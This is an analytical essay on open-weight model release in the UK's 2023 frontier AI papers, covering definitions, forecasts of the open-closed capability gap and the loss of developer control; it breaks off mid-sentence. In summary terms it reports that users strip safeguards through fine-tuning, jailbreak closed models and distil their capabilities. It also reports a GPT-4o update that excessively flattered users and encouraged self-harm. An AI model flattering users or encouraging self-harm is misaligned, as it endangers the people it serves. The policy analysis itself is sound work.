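# Open model release in the UK government's 2023 frontier AI risk papers and the Bletchley Declaration

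## The 2023 papers, the summit and what open release means

Open release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In 2023 some developers released models this way, while others kept the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models remotely. The UK government discussed this difference in a set of papers published in the last week of October 2023, just before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit was about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). None of the papers was government policy, and the Declaration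 took no position on open release.

### The setting in 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a large language model (a model trained to predict text), and made its weights available to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their leading models private. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), written by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), described a market dominated by a few private organisations that mostly released closed models. It identified Meta as the exception, a company with the resources to compete at the frontier that kept releasing larger and more capable open models. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* presented the papers as part of making the UK "a global leader in AI safety". In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced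 an AI Safety Institute (AISI) that would test new models. The next day, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon published their safety policies at the government's request. The firms the UK most wanted to involve therefore already disagreed, in practice, about whether to release weights.

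### The papers and their standing

The main text is the UK government's discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Technology's Legal Edge's *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), a legal commentary from the same week, names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as its publisher. In the paper, DSIT argued for more research into AI risk, acknowledged that some experts think some of the risks are overstated, and said it had concentrated on the evidence for risks. Because of that focus, the paper gives very little space to the benefits of openness, and its coverage is no guide to how large they are. Eight outside experts, including the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, commented on a draft. The acknowledgements state that the paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of those reviewers.

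Government sources differ by a day on when the UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023), as the web edition is titled, though the difference does not affect the question of open release. The GOV.UK listing page gives 25 October. The first press release dates publication to "today (Thursday 26 October)", and the release of 27 October dates it to "yesterday". But the first press release is stamped 25 October, so officials probably put both pages online that day with wording prepared for the next, when Sunak was to speak. If so, 25 October is the date of the page and 26 October is the date of the announcement.

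The web text of the UK government's *Frontier AI* and Annex B are both marked "Updated 28 April 2025", but the update does not appear to have changed the 2023 claims. The listing page records only one change for that day, the addition of Annex C, and the opening chapters of the October 2023 PDF match the web text almost word for word.

GO-Science based Annex A, which looks ahead to 2030, on desk research and the views of more than 50 experts, gathered between April and September 2023. Its title page reads "Not a statement of government policy", and the body includes the line "Nor is this a policy paper." GO-Science also warned that many of the references were preprints, which other researchers had not yet reviewed, and asked readers to challenge its conclusions.

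The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* assesses threats over roughly the next 18 months, excluding military uses. It names no authors. Its forecasts follow a fixed scale, in which "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance, "likely" means 55–75% and "almost certain" means 95–100%. This makes its forecasts on open models easier to check against events than most government prose, but the public cannot check the intelligence assessments it draws on. Annex B has no policy disclaimer of its own. However, the government's press release described the discussion paper and the two annexes as three parts of one report, and the listing page says the discussion paper "does not represent government policy". It seems fair to read that disclaimer as covering all three.

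Delegates at Bletchley had the five Government Office for Science (GO-Science) scenarios only in the shorter form included in Annex A. In October 2023 GO-Science had promised a fuller report "shortly". That report, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* (2024), has January 2024 on its cover, but the government published it on 28 April 2025, eighteen months after the summit papers. The contents page of its successor lists it as "the April 2024 report", which matches neither date.

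The way GO-Science built those scenarios limits what anyone can infer from them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) explains that GO-Science took five uncertainties, one of them access to models, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A scenario in which powerful open models cause harm is therefore a case for testing policies against, with no probability attached. GO-Science described the set as "written policy off", meaning that it left out anything the UK government might do in response.

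DSIT's guidance to companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), followed on 27 October. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*, identifies the department as publisher. The guidance lists nine processes that a developer's safety policy might include, from testing models for dangerous capabilities to protecting weights against theft. DSIT addressed it to "a very small number" of organisations at the cutting edge and to people who wanted to understand those organisations' policies. A written statement to UK Parliament later described its purpose as sharing best practice.

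The disclaimer in this guidance is narrower than the others. DSIT wrote that the guidance "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", which means it is not binding but does not quite rule out that the government held the views in it. DSIT also said that it was not suggesting any particular combination of measures, yet it used the words "We suggest" to propose two processes beyond the six that many leading companies had already accepted in July 2023. The guidance is best read as non-binding advice that includes some of DSIT's own opinions. GOV.UK lists the government's companion page on the companies' own policies as a "Policy paper", but that is a website category and does not make the guidance policy.

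The last text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a joint statement by governments that records shared concerns and an agenda for cooperation. New Zealand joined the signatories in October 2024. The declaration differs from the papers in authority and length because other governments had to agree to every line.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

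A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that applies them to the text a user types. DSIT said frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters and noted that these do not map cleanly onto concepts a person could understand. The developer specifies a learning process that produces the numbers, rather than writing them by hand.

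That process has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model works through millions or billions of documents and predicts each next word. Its guesses are random at the start. A standard measure of its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The error is about 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.7 when *p* is 50%. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the weights come to encode grammar, facts, some ability to write code, and much else that helps with predicting the next word.

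In the second phase, fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller, carefully chosen dataset. The aim is to make the model better at a particular task or to steer its behaviour, for instance by training it on examples of refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning builds many of a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests, into its weights.

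DSIT reported that pre-training takes up the vast majority of the computing power used in development. It put total development costs for the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds in 2023 and expected them to reach hundreds of millions or even billions before long. Fine-tuning can improve a model in a given field for "a tiny fraction" of the cost of pre-training. Anyone who obtains finished weights therefore needs to pay only for fine-tuning, and DSIT concluded that a wide range of actors could cheaply improve frontier models if they had easy access to pre-trained ones.

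GO-Science was less sure about "cheaply". In Annex A it wrote that even running or fine-tuning open models required more computing power than an average academic group had. I think the two statements are compatible only if they use different standards of comparison.

DSIT compared the cost of fine-tuning with the cost of building a frontier model from scratch, and GO-Science compared it with a university budget. Publishing weights removes the largest cost of having a capable model, but someone still has to pay for the hardware.

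### API access and open release

DSIT described two common ways of giving others access to a model. One is an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. The model runs there, and the customer receives only its answer. The developer can log requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, replace the model with a corrected version, suspend a customer or close the service. A chatbot on a website works in much the same way for the user.

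In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Users can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines, without sending requests through the developer's servers. They can also fine-tune the model for purposes the developer never considered or would have refused. The release does not include filters that ran on the developer's servers, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the weights.

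Developers can also choose arrangements between closed and open release that give different groups different kinds of access. A developer can let customers fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights, or give selected researchers deeper access than the public gets. In the guidance, DSIT recommended similar access for outside evaluators, so that they could fine-tune a model securely and study versions without safeguards while the developer guarded against leaks.

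### Open-weight and open-source

In software, "open source" describes a program whose licence lets anyone study, change and pass on its human-readable code. A model's weights are the product of training rather than source code. Someone who has them can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it without the training code and data. A fully open-source model includes the weights, training code and data, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. An open-weight model is any model whose weights are public, whatever else the developer withholds. Llama 2 was an open-weight model because Meta released the weights under its own licence, which restricted use, and did not publish the training data.

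The distinction matters little for misuse, since a person who wants to strip out safeguards needs the weights but not a permissive licence. It matters more for the benefits. GO-Science said open systems let a larger community of developers find biases and faults. Outsiders with the weights can test how a model behaves, but without the training data they will often struggle to trace a bias to its source.

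The 2023 papers use several terms for open release. DSIT used "open release (often referred to as open source)" in the discussion paper and "open-sourcing" in the guidance two days later, sometimes with quotation marks around "open-source". GO-Science contrasted "open-source" with "closed" models in Annex A. Annex B also uses "open-source", but when it lists "open source" among its own materials, alongside intelligence assessments, the term means publicly available information. By June 2026 GO-Science was writing "open-weight". In most of the 2023 passages, "open source" is best read as open release, because the consequences discussed follow from publishing the weights alone.

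| Document | Author | Status | Most direct treatment of open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper, October 2023 | DSIT | Discussion paper; not a policy position | Passage on tracking how frontier systems are deployed or used |
| Annex A, October 2023 | GO-Science | Evidence paper; not a statement of policy | Paragraphs 47–48, on open and closed models |
| Annex B, October 2023 | Not named | Security assessment; no disclaimer of its own | Paragraph 4, on the spread of open-source models |
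| Annex C, dated January 2024, published April 2025 | GO-Science | Scenarios, "written policy off" | Trade-off headed "How openly accessible" |
| Guidance to companies, 27 October 2023 | DSIT | Non-binding reference for developers | Advice on open-sourcing, under preparations to pause |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint statement by governments | None |

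## Whether an open model could count as frontier AI

The government's 2023 papers were about frontier AI, so an open model fell squarely within their scope only if it met the definition of that term. On the best general measure available, open models have met it only briefly. This is partly because closed models have usually been better, and partly because the definition makes a model's status depend on what its competitors can do.

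### The definition, clause by clause

The UK government's Annex A and Annex B use the same definition of frontier AI, which begins with "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Neither paper gives a numerical threshold for "highly capable", but "general-purpose" excludes specialised models, however good they are. GO-Science expected strong but narrow models to come from many sources, built with data from a single application. An open model fine-tuned to beat every general model at one dangerous task would not count as frontier AI on that basis alone.

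The last clause requires a model to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This makes the definition relative. If the best model scores 100 on some test, another that scores 100 is also at the frontier. If a competitor then releases one that scores 110, the older two no longer qualify, even though neither has changed. Closed models lose frontier status in the same way, as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did long ago.

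Anyone applying the definition has to decide how close a model must come to "match" the "most advanced" models, and how many models those are, because the papers don't settle either question. They also have to choose how to compare capability, which is hard to treat as a single quantity. GO-Science's glossary defined it as both the range of tasks a system can perform and its proficiency at them, so a model might equal the leader at writing code but fall short at making long plans. GO-Science acknowledged that experts disagreed about how to measure progress.

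The word "today's" in the definition refers to the date on which someone makes the comparison. In its scenarios for 2030, GO-Science took frontier AI to mean "the most capable and general models available in 2030". If "today's" had meant October 2023, the definition would have set a permanent bar at about the level of GPT-4, which open models cleared in 2024.

One passage doesn't fit this reading. GO-Science wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". Yet the most advanced models of 2023 necessarily met any standard based on matching the best models of that year. The passage makes sense only if GO-Science also treated "highly capable general-purpose" as a fixed standard that no model had yet reached. This was probably loose drafting, since the same paper calls the models of its day frontier AI throughout.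 Still, a fixed standard would have affected open models differently, because a model that met it could not later stop qualifying.

### Meta's awkward place in Annex A

GO-Science expected in its executive summary that a few well-resourced companies would build frontier models, while open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". But paragraph 49 listed Meta, alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among the companies likely to develop frontier AI in the near future. It added that "others without public Frontier AI", such as Amazon and Apple, might join them within 18 months. This wording implies that the four named companies already had public frontier models, and Meta's best-known public model was the open-weight Llama 2.

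Although the summary grouped models by how people could access them, paragraph 49 grouped companies by what they could afford. GO-Science expected open models to stay behind because academics, open-source communities and most start-ups could not pay for enough computing power, and the cost of training a leading model was rising. These reasons apply to poorly funded developers, but not to a company that can afford a frontier model and chooses to publish the weights.

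In paragraph 53, GO-Science named Meta as an exception directly after reporting the experts' view that open models would not catch up. The summary leaves this exception out. A minister who read only the summary could easily have concluded that open models were inherently behind, although in the body of the paper this depended partly on Meta's decisions.

Later releases show that whether a model is open depends on its developer's decision. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a table of models and how their developers released them. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released the stronger GPT-5 through an API two days later. Meta also used an API to offer Muse Spark, its April 2026 model.

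### What the government forecast

The UK government's Annex B held that open-source models were "highly unlikely" to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025. The full probability yardstick has seven bands:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
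| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Highly unlikely" here allows up to a one-in-five chance of open models taking the lead, which is more than the phrase suggests in ordinary speech. It was "almost certain" that open models would improve. The deadline is slightly vague. Annex B's 18-month horizon would end in April 2025, but extending the period to the end of that year does not change the forecast's outcome.

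Annex A gave a less specific forecast, reporting that the "balance of opinion" among the experts GO-Science consulted was that open models would not catch up with the frontier laboratories. It gave no probability or date, and did not state how many experts disagreed. It said new training methods or model designs could prove the forecast wrong if they achieved similar performance with much less computing power.

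An open model would have had to surpass the leading closed models to prove Annex B's forecast wrong, but only match them to prove the experts in Annex A wrong. Matching them is also enough to meet the definition of frontier AI, so an open model could become frontier AI without contradicting Annex B's forecast.

### What happened

For about seven weeks in the summer of 2024, an open model arguably met the summit's definition. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released on 23 July, on par with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama scored 128 and Claude 130, but Epoch counts a model as having caught up when the difference is not statistically significant. The tie lasted until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September.

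Annex B's forecast still held, because Llama had not taken the lead. The experts' view in Annex A was wrong for those seven weeks because of Meta, the company that GO-Science had singled out. Meta did not lack computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, compared with 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The better-known challenge came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Ege Erdil described R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found, using a benchmark called WeirdML, that R1 came out four months after o1-preview and still had not fully caught up with it. In Epoch AI's 2026 scores, DeepSeek's improved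 R1 of May 2025 has 142.2, just below the 142.8 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and further below the 147.3 of o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025.

R1 did support GO-Science's caveat about cheaper training. The May version was far more capable than GPT-4, though Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Computing power still gave the closed laboratories an advantage, but it was a weaker barrier than the experts' reasoning implied.

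The forecasts were mostly accurate. However, one correct forecast cannot show that 10–20% was the right probability, because the same outcome would also have been consistent with a forecast of 2%.

### How far behind open models are

Being behind can mean two things. Let *C*(*t*) be the score of the best closed model available on day *t*, and *O*(*t*) the score of the best open one. The difference in capability is *C*(*t*) − *O*(*t*). The open-weight lag is a length of time: the number of days since the best closed model was last no better than the open model is now. In symbols,

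*L*(*t*) = *t* − max{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ *O*(*t*)}.

In October 2025 Epoch AI announced that the best open models had lagged the best closed models by around three months since January 2023. It calculated an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. To do this, it plotted the best open and closed scores over time and measured how many months separated the two lines at each level of capability. The gap in scores at a given time averaged 7 points.

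For its next estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the underlying benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months and the average difference was 8 points.

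That 5% rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The rule matters for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Epoch also said the 8-point difference was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

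Epoch described the gap as slightly larger than before, but the rise from about three months to four is weak evidence of a trend. Four months lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the two estimates average over different things.

AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. The report used other organisations' data to count the months until an open model equalled or beat each leading closed model. The gap was four months on an index of eight benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. It was eight months on tests by the non-profit METR, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, and AISI called this figure an upper bound. AISI suggested that the two gaps may differ because developers outside the lead tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because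 open models struggle more with long, multi-step tasks.

AISI's own tests came in July 2026 and covered only cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

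| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | About 3 months (3.5) |
| AISI, December 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 4 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | METR's length of task | Up to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
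| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures measure different things. The shortest lags come from broad indexes of mostly familiar benchmarks, and the longer ones tend to come from long or specialised tasks. Epoch AI warned that its own estimate may be too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests whose questions developers cannot practise on. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. AISI noted that its estimate may be too long, because it had made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair summary for general capability in 2025 and 2026, though the lower end relies on the most forgiving tests.

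An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them, if the closed frontier has just jumped. In June 2026 the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

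### Llama 2 and GLM-5.2 under the definition

Llama 2 was general-purpose and could perform a wide variety of tasks, so whether it counted as frontier AI in October 2023 depended on how it compared with GPT-4. Its largest version scores 113 in Epoch AI's 2026 index, against 126 for GPT-4 as released in March 2023, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Officials had no such index in 2023, but with hindsight Llama 2 was not frontier AI. Paragraph 49 of Annex A is reasonable about Meta's resources but overrates its model.

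GLM-5.2 is a harder case because the definition is relative and the most capable models changed in the months before its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 through an API on 5 February 2026. It was among the most capable models of the time on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so its cyber skills were frontier capabilities. In April, two more closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for experts with ten years' experience.

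GLM-5.2 would have been at the cyber frontier if Z.ai had published its weights in February. By June the standard was Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 fell short of it. The same skills had counted as frontier AI when Anthropic could monitor how customers used them, but no longer did by the time anyone could download them. Opus 4.6 was no longer at the frontier either, but Anthropic could still restrict it.

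The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. It found that the model was level with Opus 4.6 on cyber capabilities and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on overall capabilities. In its full assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

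In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights and found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder reported that it outperformed GLM-5.2.

### Behind the frontier is not the same as harmless

None of the 2023 papers argues outright that open release is a secondary matter because open models will stay behind the frontier. In Annex B, a warning about the spread of open models directly follows the forecast that they will stay behind. But a reader could still draw that conclusion from the papers' scope, because if the papers are about frontier AI and open models are behind the frontier, open models seem to fall outside their subject.

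The inference is flawed because the forecast was about how models rank against each other. GO-Science itself wrote that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it. A model that can help someone break into a network can still do so after a better model appears.

Rank matters in one respect. AISI described the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If defenders use those months to find and repair flaws, an open model that arrives later will do less damage than it would have done at the frontier. But this gives defenders only until the open model's release to prepare, and it assumes that the repairs reach users by then.

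Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. Epoch estimated that the model trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months. Epoch had also found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

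Open models will not necessarily stay the same distance behind. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would reproduce the jumps of April 2026. Its trends report also listed factors that might change the gap, including the cost of training and whether the leading open developers keep publishing their weights.

### Relative and fixed thresholds

The alternative to a relative definition is a fixed line, such as a level of capability. Suppose a government had drawn the line in 2023 at GPT-4's score on Epoch AI's index, later calculated as 126. Llama 2, at 113, would have fallen below it. Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, would be above it and would stay there whatever OpenAI or Anthropic released next. Under the summit's definition, both models are "not frontier", even though 38 points separate them.

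A fixed threshold, by contrast, covers more models over time. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and relatively weak model by 2026 standards, scores 146, and a rule written around GPT-4 would now cover many everyday products. A government could keep raising the threshold, but each time it would have to judge which older capabilities no longer mattered, whereas a relative definition drops them automatically. A better option is to tie the threshold to a particular dangerous ability, as companies do when they set risk thresholds for their own models. This was difficult in 2023 because, as GO-Science noted, there were no agreed metrics for dangerous characteristics. A relative definition was a reasonable way to choose a subject for a two-day summit about the newest systems, but it was poorly suited to deciding which models could be safely ignored.

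The other kind of fixed line is the amount of computation used in training. It is attractive because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model. Take an illustrative threshold of 10²⁵ operations and Epoch AI's estimates:

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Capability score | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | Open | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
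| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Not scored | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes |

The threshold works for 2023 models, separating GPT-4 from Llama 2. By 2026 it misses Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on capability and used a little over a quarter of the computation. DeepSeek V4-Pro falls 3% short of the threshold, but estimates of this kind are far too imprecise to establish which side it is on. GO-Science had said that more efficient training could upset its experts' forecast. Such training has not put open models in the lead, but it has let them surpass the capabilities of 2023 models while staying under a limit based on that year's computation.

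## The discussion paper's argument that open release ends a developer's control

DSIT briefly discussed what changes when a developer publishes a model in the UK government's discussion paper, under a heading about the difficulty of tracking how people deploy and use frontier AI. It wanted such tracking to monitor misuse, notice malfunctions and establish who is liable for harm.

DSIT did not set out its argument formally. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

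1. Open release is permanent. Other people can go on copying, altering and using the model whatever the developer later decides.
2. Fine-tuning is fairly cheap, and anyone with the weights can use it to add capabilities or remove safety features.
3. People can run a released model privately, and nobody else would be likely to notice.
4. Misuse of an openly released model is therefore harder to prevent, notice and attribute than misuse through an API.

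DSIT left readers to draw their own conclusion, and did not conclude that developers should keep their weights private. In the sentence that warns of misuse, it also called open release "essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety. The risk and the benefit both come from people being able to alter the model. A researcher studying how a model's refusals work needs to alter it, as does a criminal who wants to remove them, and a developer who publishes the weights makes them available to both.

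DSIT cited no source for the concession, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) provide support for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They pointed out that several kinds of safety and security research need access to model weights, and that the filters on closed models make some studies impossible. One team that wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, had to use models without filters.

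### Permanence

DSIT gave no reference for its claim that release is permanent, and hardly needed one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explained in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and malicious users have good reason not to, since they want to exploit the flaw. Kapoor and colleagues, who were much more sympathetic to openness, agreed on the facts. A developer can work with distribution sites to stop further downloads, but existing copies remain and their owners can pass them on.

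*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open release with two OpenAI models from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI could not take that model back if it proved dangerous, though this example is not evidence that it is.

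A model that remains permanently available can still fall out of use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) suggests that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that developers can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Most ordinary users would probably switch, but those who prefer the old version because it is less safe would not.

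The permanence of an open release also helps researchers. Closed developers regularly retire their models, as Kapoor and colleagues complained, and other researchers then cannot repeat experiments on them. The discussion paper is right that open release ends a developer's control, but whether that counts against releasing a model depends on what the model can do.

### What fine-tuning can change

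DSIT's footnote on cheap fine-tuning cited a newspaper report about technology leaders calling for government action and a 2022 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues on making harmful fine-tuning more expensive. DSIT thought it was too early to judge whether the paper's approach would work. These sources were weak support for a claim that much of the argument depends on, but the claim has held up.

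Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often miss this.

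DSIT treated removing safeguards and adding capabilities as one problem, but adding capabilities is harder. Removing a refusal gives access to knowledge already in the weights, while teaching a model something it never learned requires someone to find or create suitable data. A developer might therefore be able to make a released model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous knowledge out of it.

Kapoor and colleagues noted that customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can also undermine its safeguards, though the developer can still step in. Licences are the main remaining restraint on how people use an open model, and DSIT observed in another footnote that users often disregard them. Özcan and colleagues give a later example, in which Chinese users allegedly put Meta's open models to military uses that the licence explicitly prohibited.

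### Who would notice

Private use matters most for detection, and DSIT offered no evidence on it. The chance of detection depends on where the model runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguished between a user's own machine, general rented computing, and services that specialise in hosting models. The developer sees none of this use by default, but a specialist host knows which models its customers are running and could agree to some monitoring. The largest open models need costly hardware, so many of their users will probably go through a host. "Undetected" is too strong a word for those users, though it is accurate for a group that has its own machines and the skill to use them.

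Some users have good reasons to want that privacy. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company.

An API log also may not show whether a request is misuse. A request to find flaws in a piece of software could come from an attacker or from the people who maintain it, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that developers could reliably tell these apart. The developer could still examine the log after an attack, but it might not have recognised the request as misuse when it arrived.

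Attribution is harder still with open models. Casper and colleagues describe supply chains in which one group publishes a model and others, often in different countries, modify and redistribute it. Any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, and investigators then have to work out who is accountable. The UK AI Security Institute sees some promise in methods that identify a modified model's ancestry or place a hidden mark in its weights, though people can defeat these methods with some effort. The institute compares them to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. Like fingerprints, they help only after investigators have found something to examine, so they do not uncover someone who is using a model in private.

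### The comparison with API access and theft

The UK government's discussion paper contains most of the objections to treating API access as the safe alternative. DSIT wrote that safeguards against harmful requests were not robust, and that users who tried to get round them had succeeded, often by simple means. A closed model can therefore help a criminal too. Its advantage is that the developer can then block the technique for everybody and suspend the account.

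An API can also let others copy some of a model's capabilities, because they can collect its answers and train a second, often smaller, model to imitate them. DSIT's example was Alpaca, an openly released model of 2023 whose makers trained it on responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca did not have the same safety features. OpenAI had not published GPT-3.5's weights, but some of the model's capabilities were now outside its control. DSIT claimed only that "some" capabilities might be extracted this way. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites research from the same year which suggests that even a safeguarded model's answers may help to train another model for harmful tasks.

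DSIT added that APIs may require less skill and fewer resources than open models, "potentially lowering the bar for misuse". This is a good counterpoint to the rest of the passage, because the people who would gain most from a model's help are often those least able to install and modify one. The point has probably weakened since 2023, because novices can now use the thousands of modified models that Casper and colleagues describe instead of modifying one themselves.

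A developer can also lose control of a model through theft. Citing forthcoming work by Nevo and Lahav, DSIT warned that developers would need to invest much more in security to protect their weights from the best-resourced attackers. A thief could use and modify the model without detection, as could someone who had downloaded an openly released one. The effects on society differ, however, because theft gives the model to one group, probably a capable one, while open release gives it to everyone, including researchers and defenders who might find its faults.

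| | API access | Stolen weights | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | Customers the developer accepts | The thief, and anyone the thief shares it with | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Whether the developer can see its use | Yes, though the purpose may be unclear | No | Not by default; some hosts could help |
| Whether the developer can correct a flaw | Yes, for all users | No | Only for users who install the new version |
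| Whether the developer can withdraw it | Yes | No | It can stop its own downloads but not existing copies |
| Whether outsiders can study the weights | Only on the developer's terms | No | Yes |

A developer with poor security gets less protection from keeping its weights private than DSIT's two-way comparison implies, because the weights could be stolen. That is not a good reason to publish them, since the theft may never happen.

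### Marginal risk

Everything so far concerns how much control a developer loses. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much danger the loss creates. They called this the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search. If *R* stands for the expected harm from one kind of misuse, then

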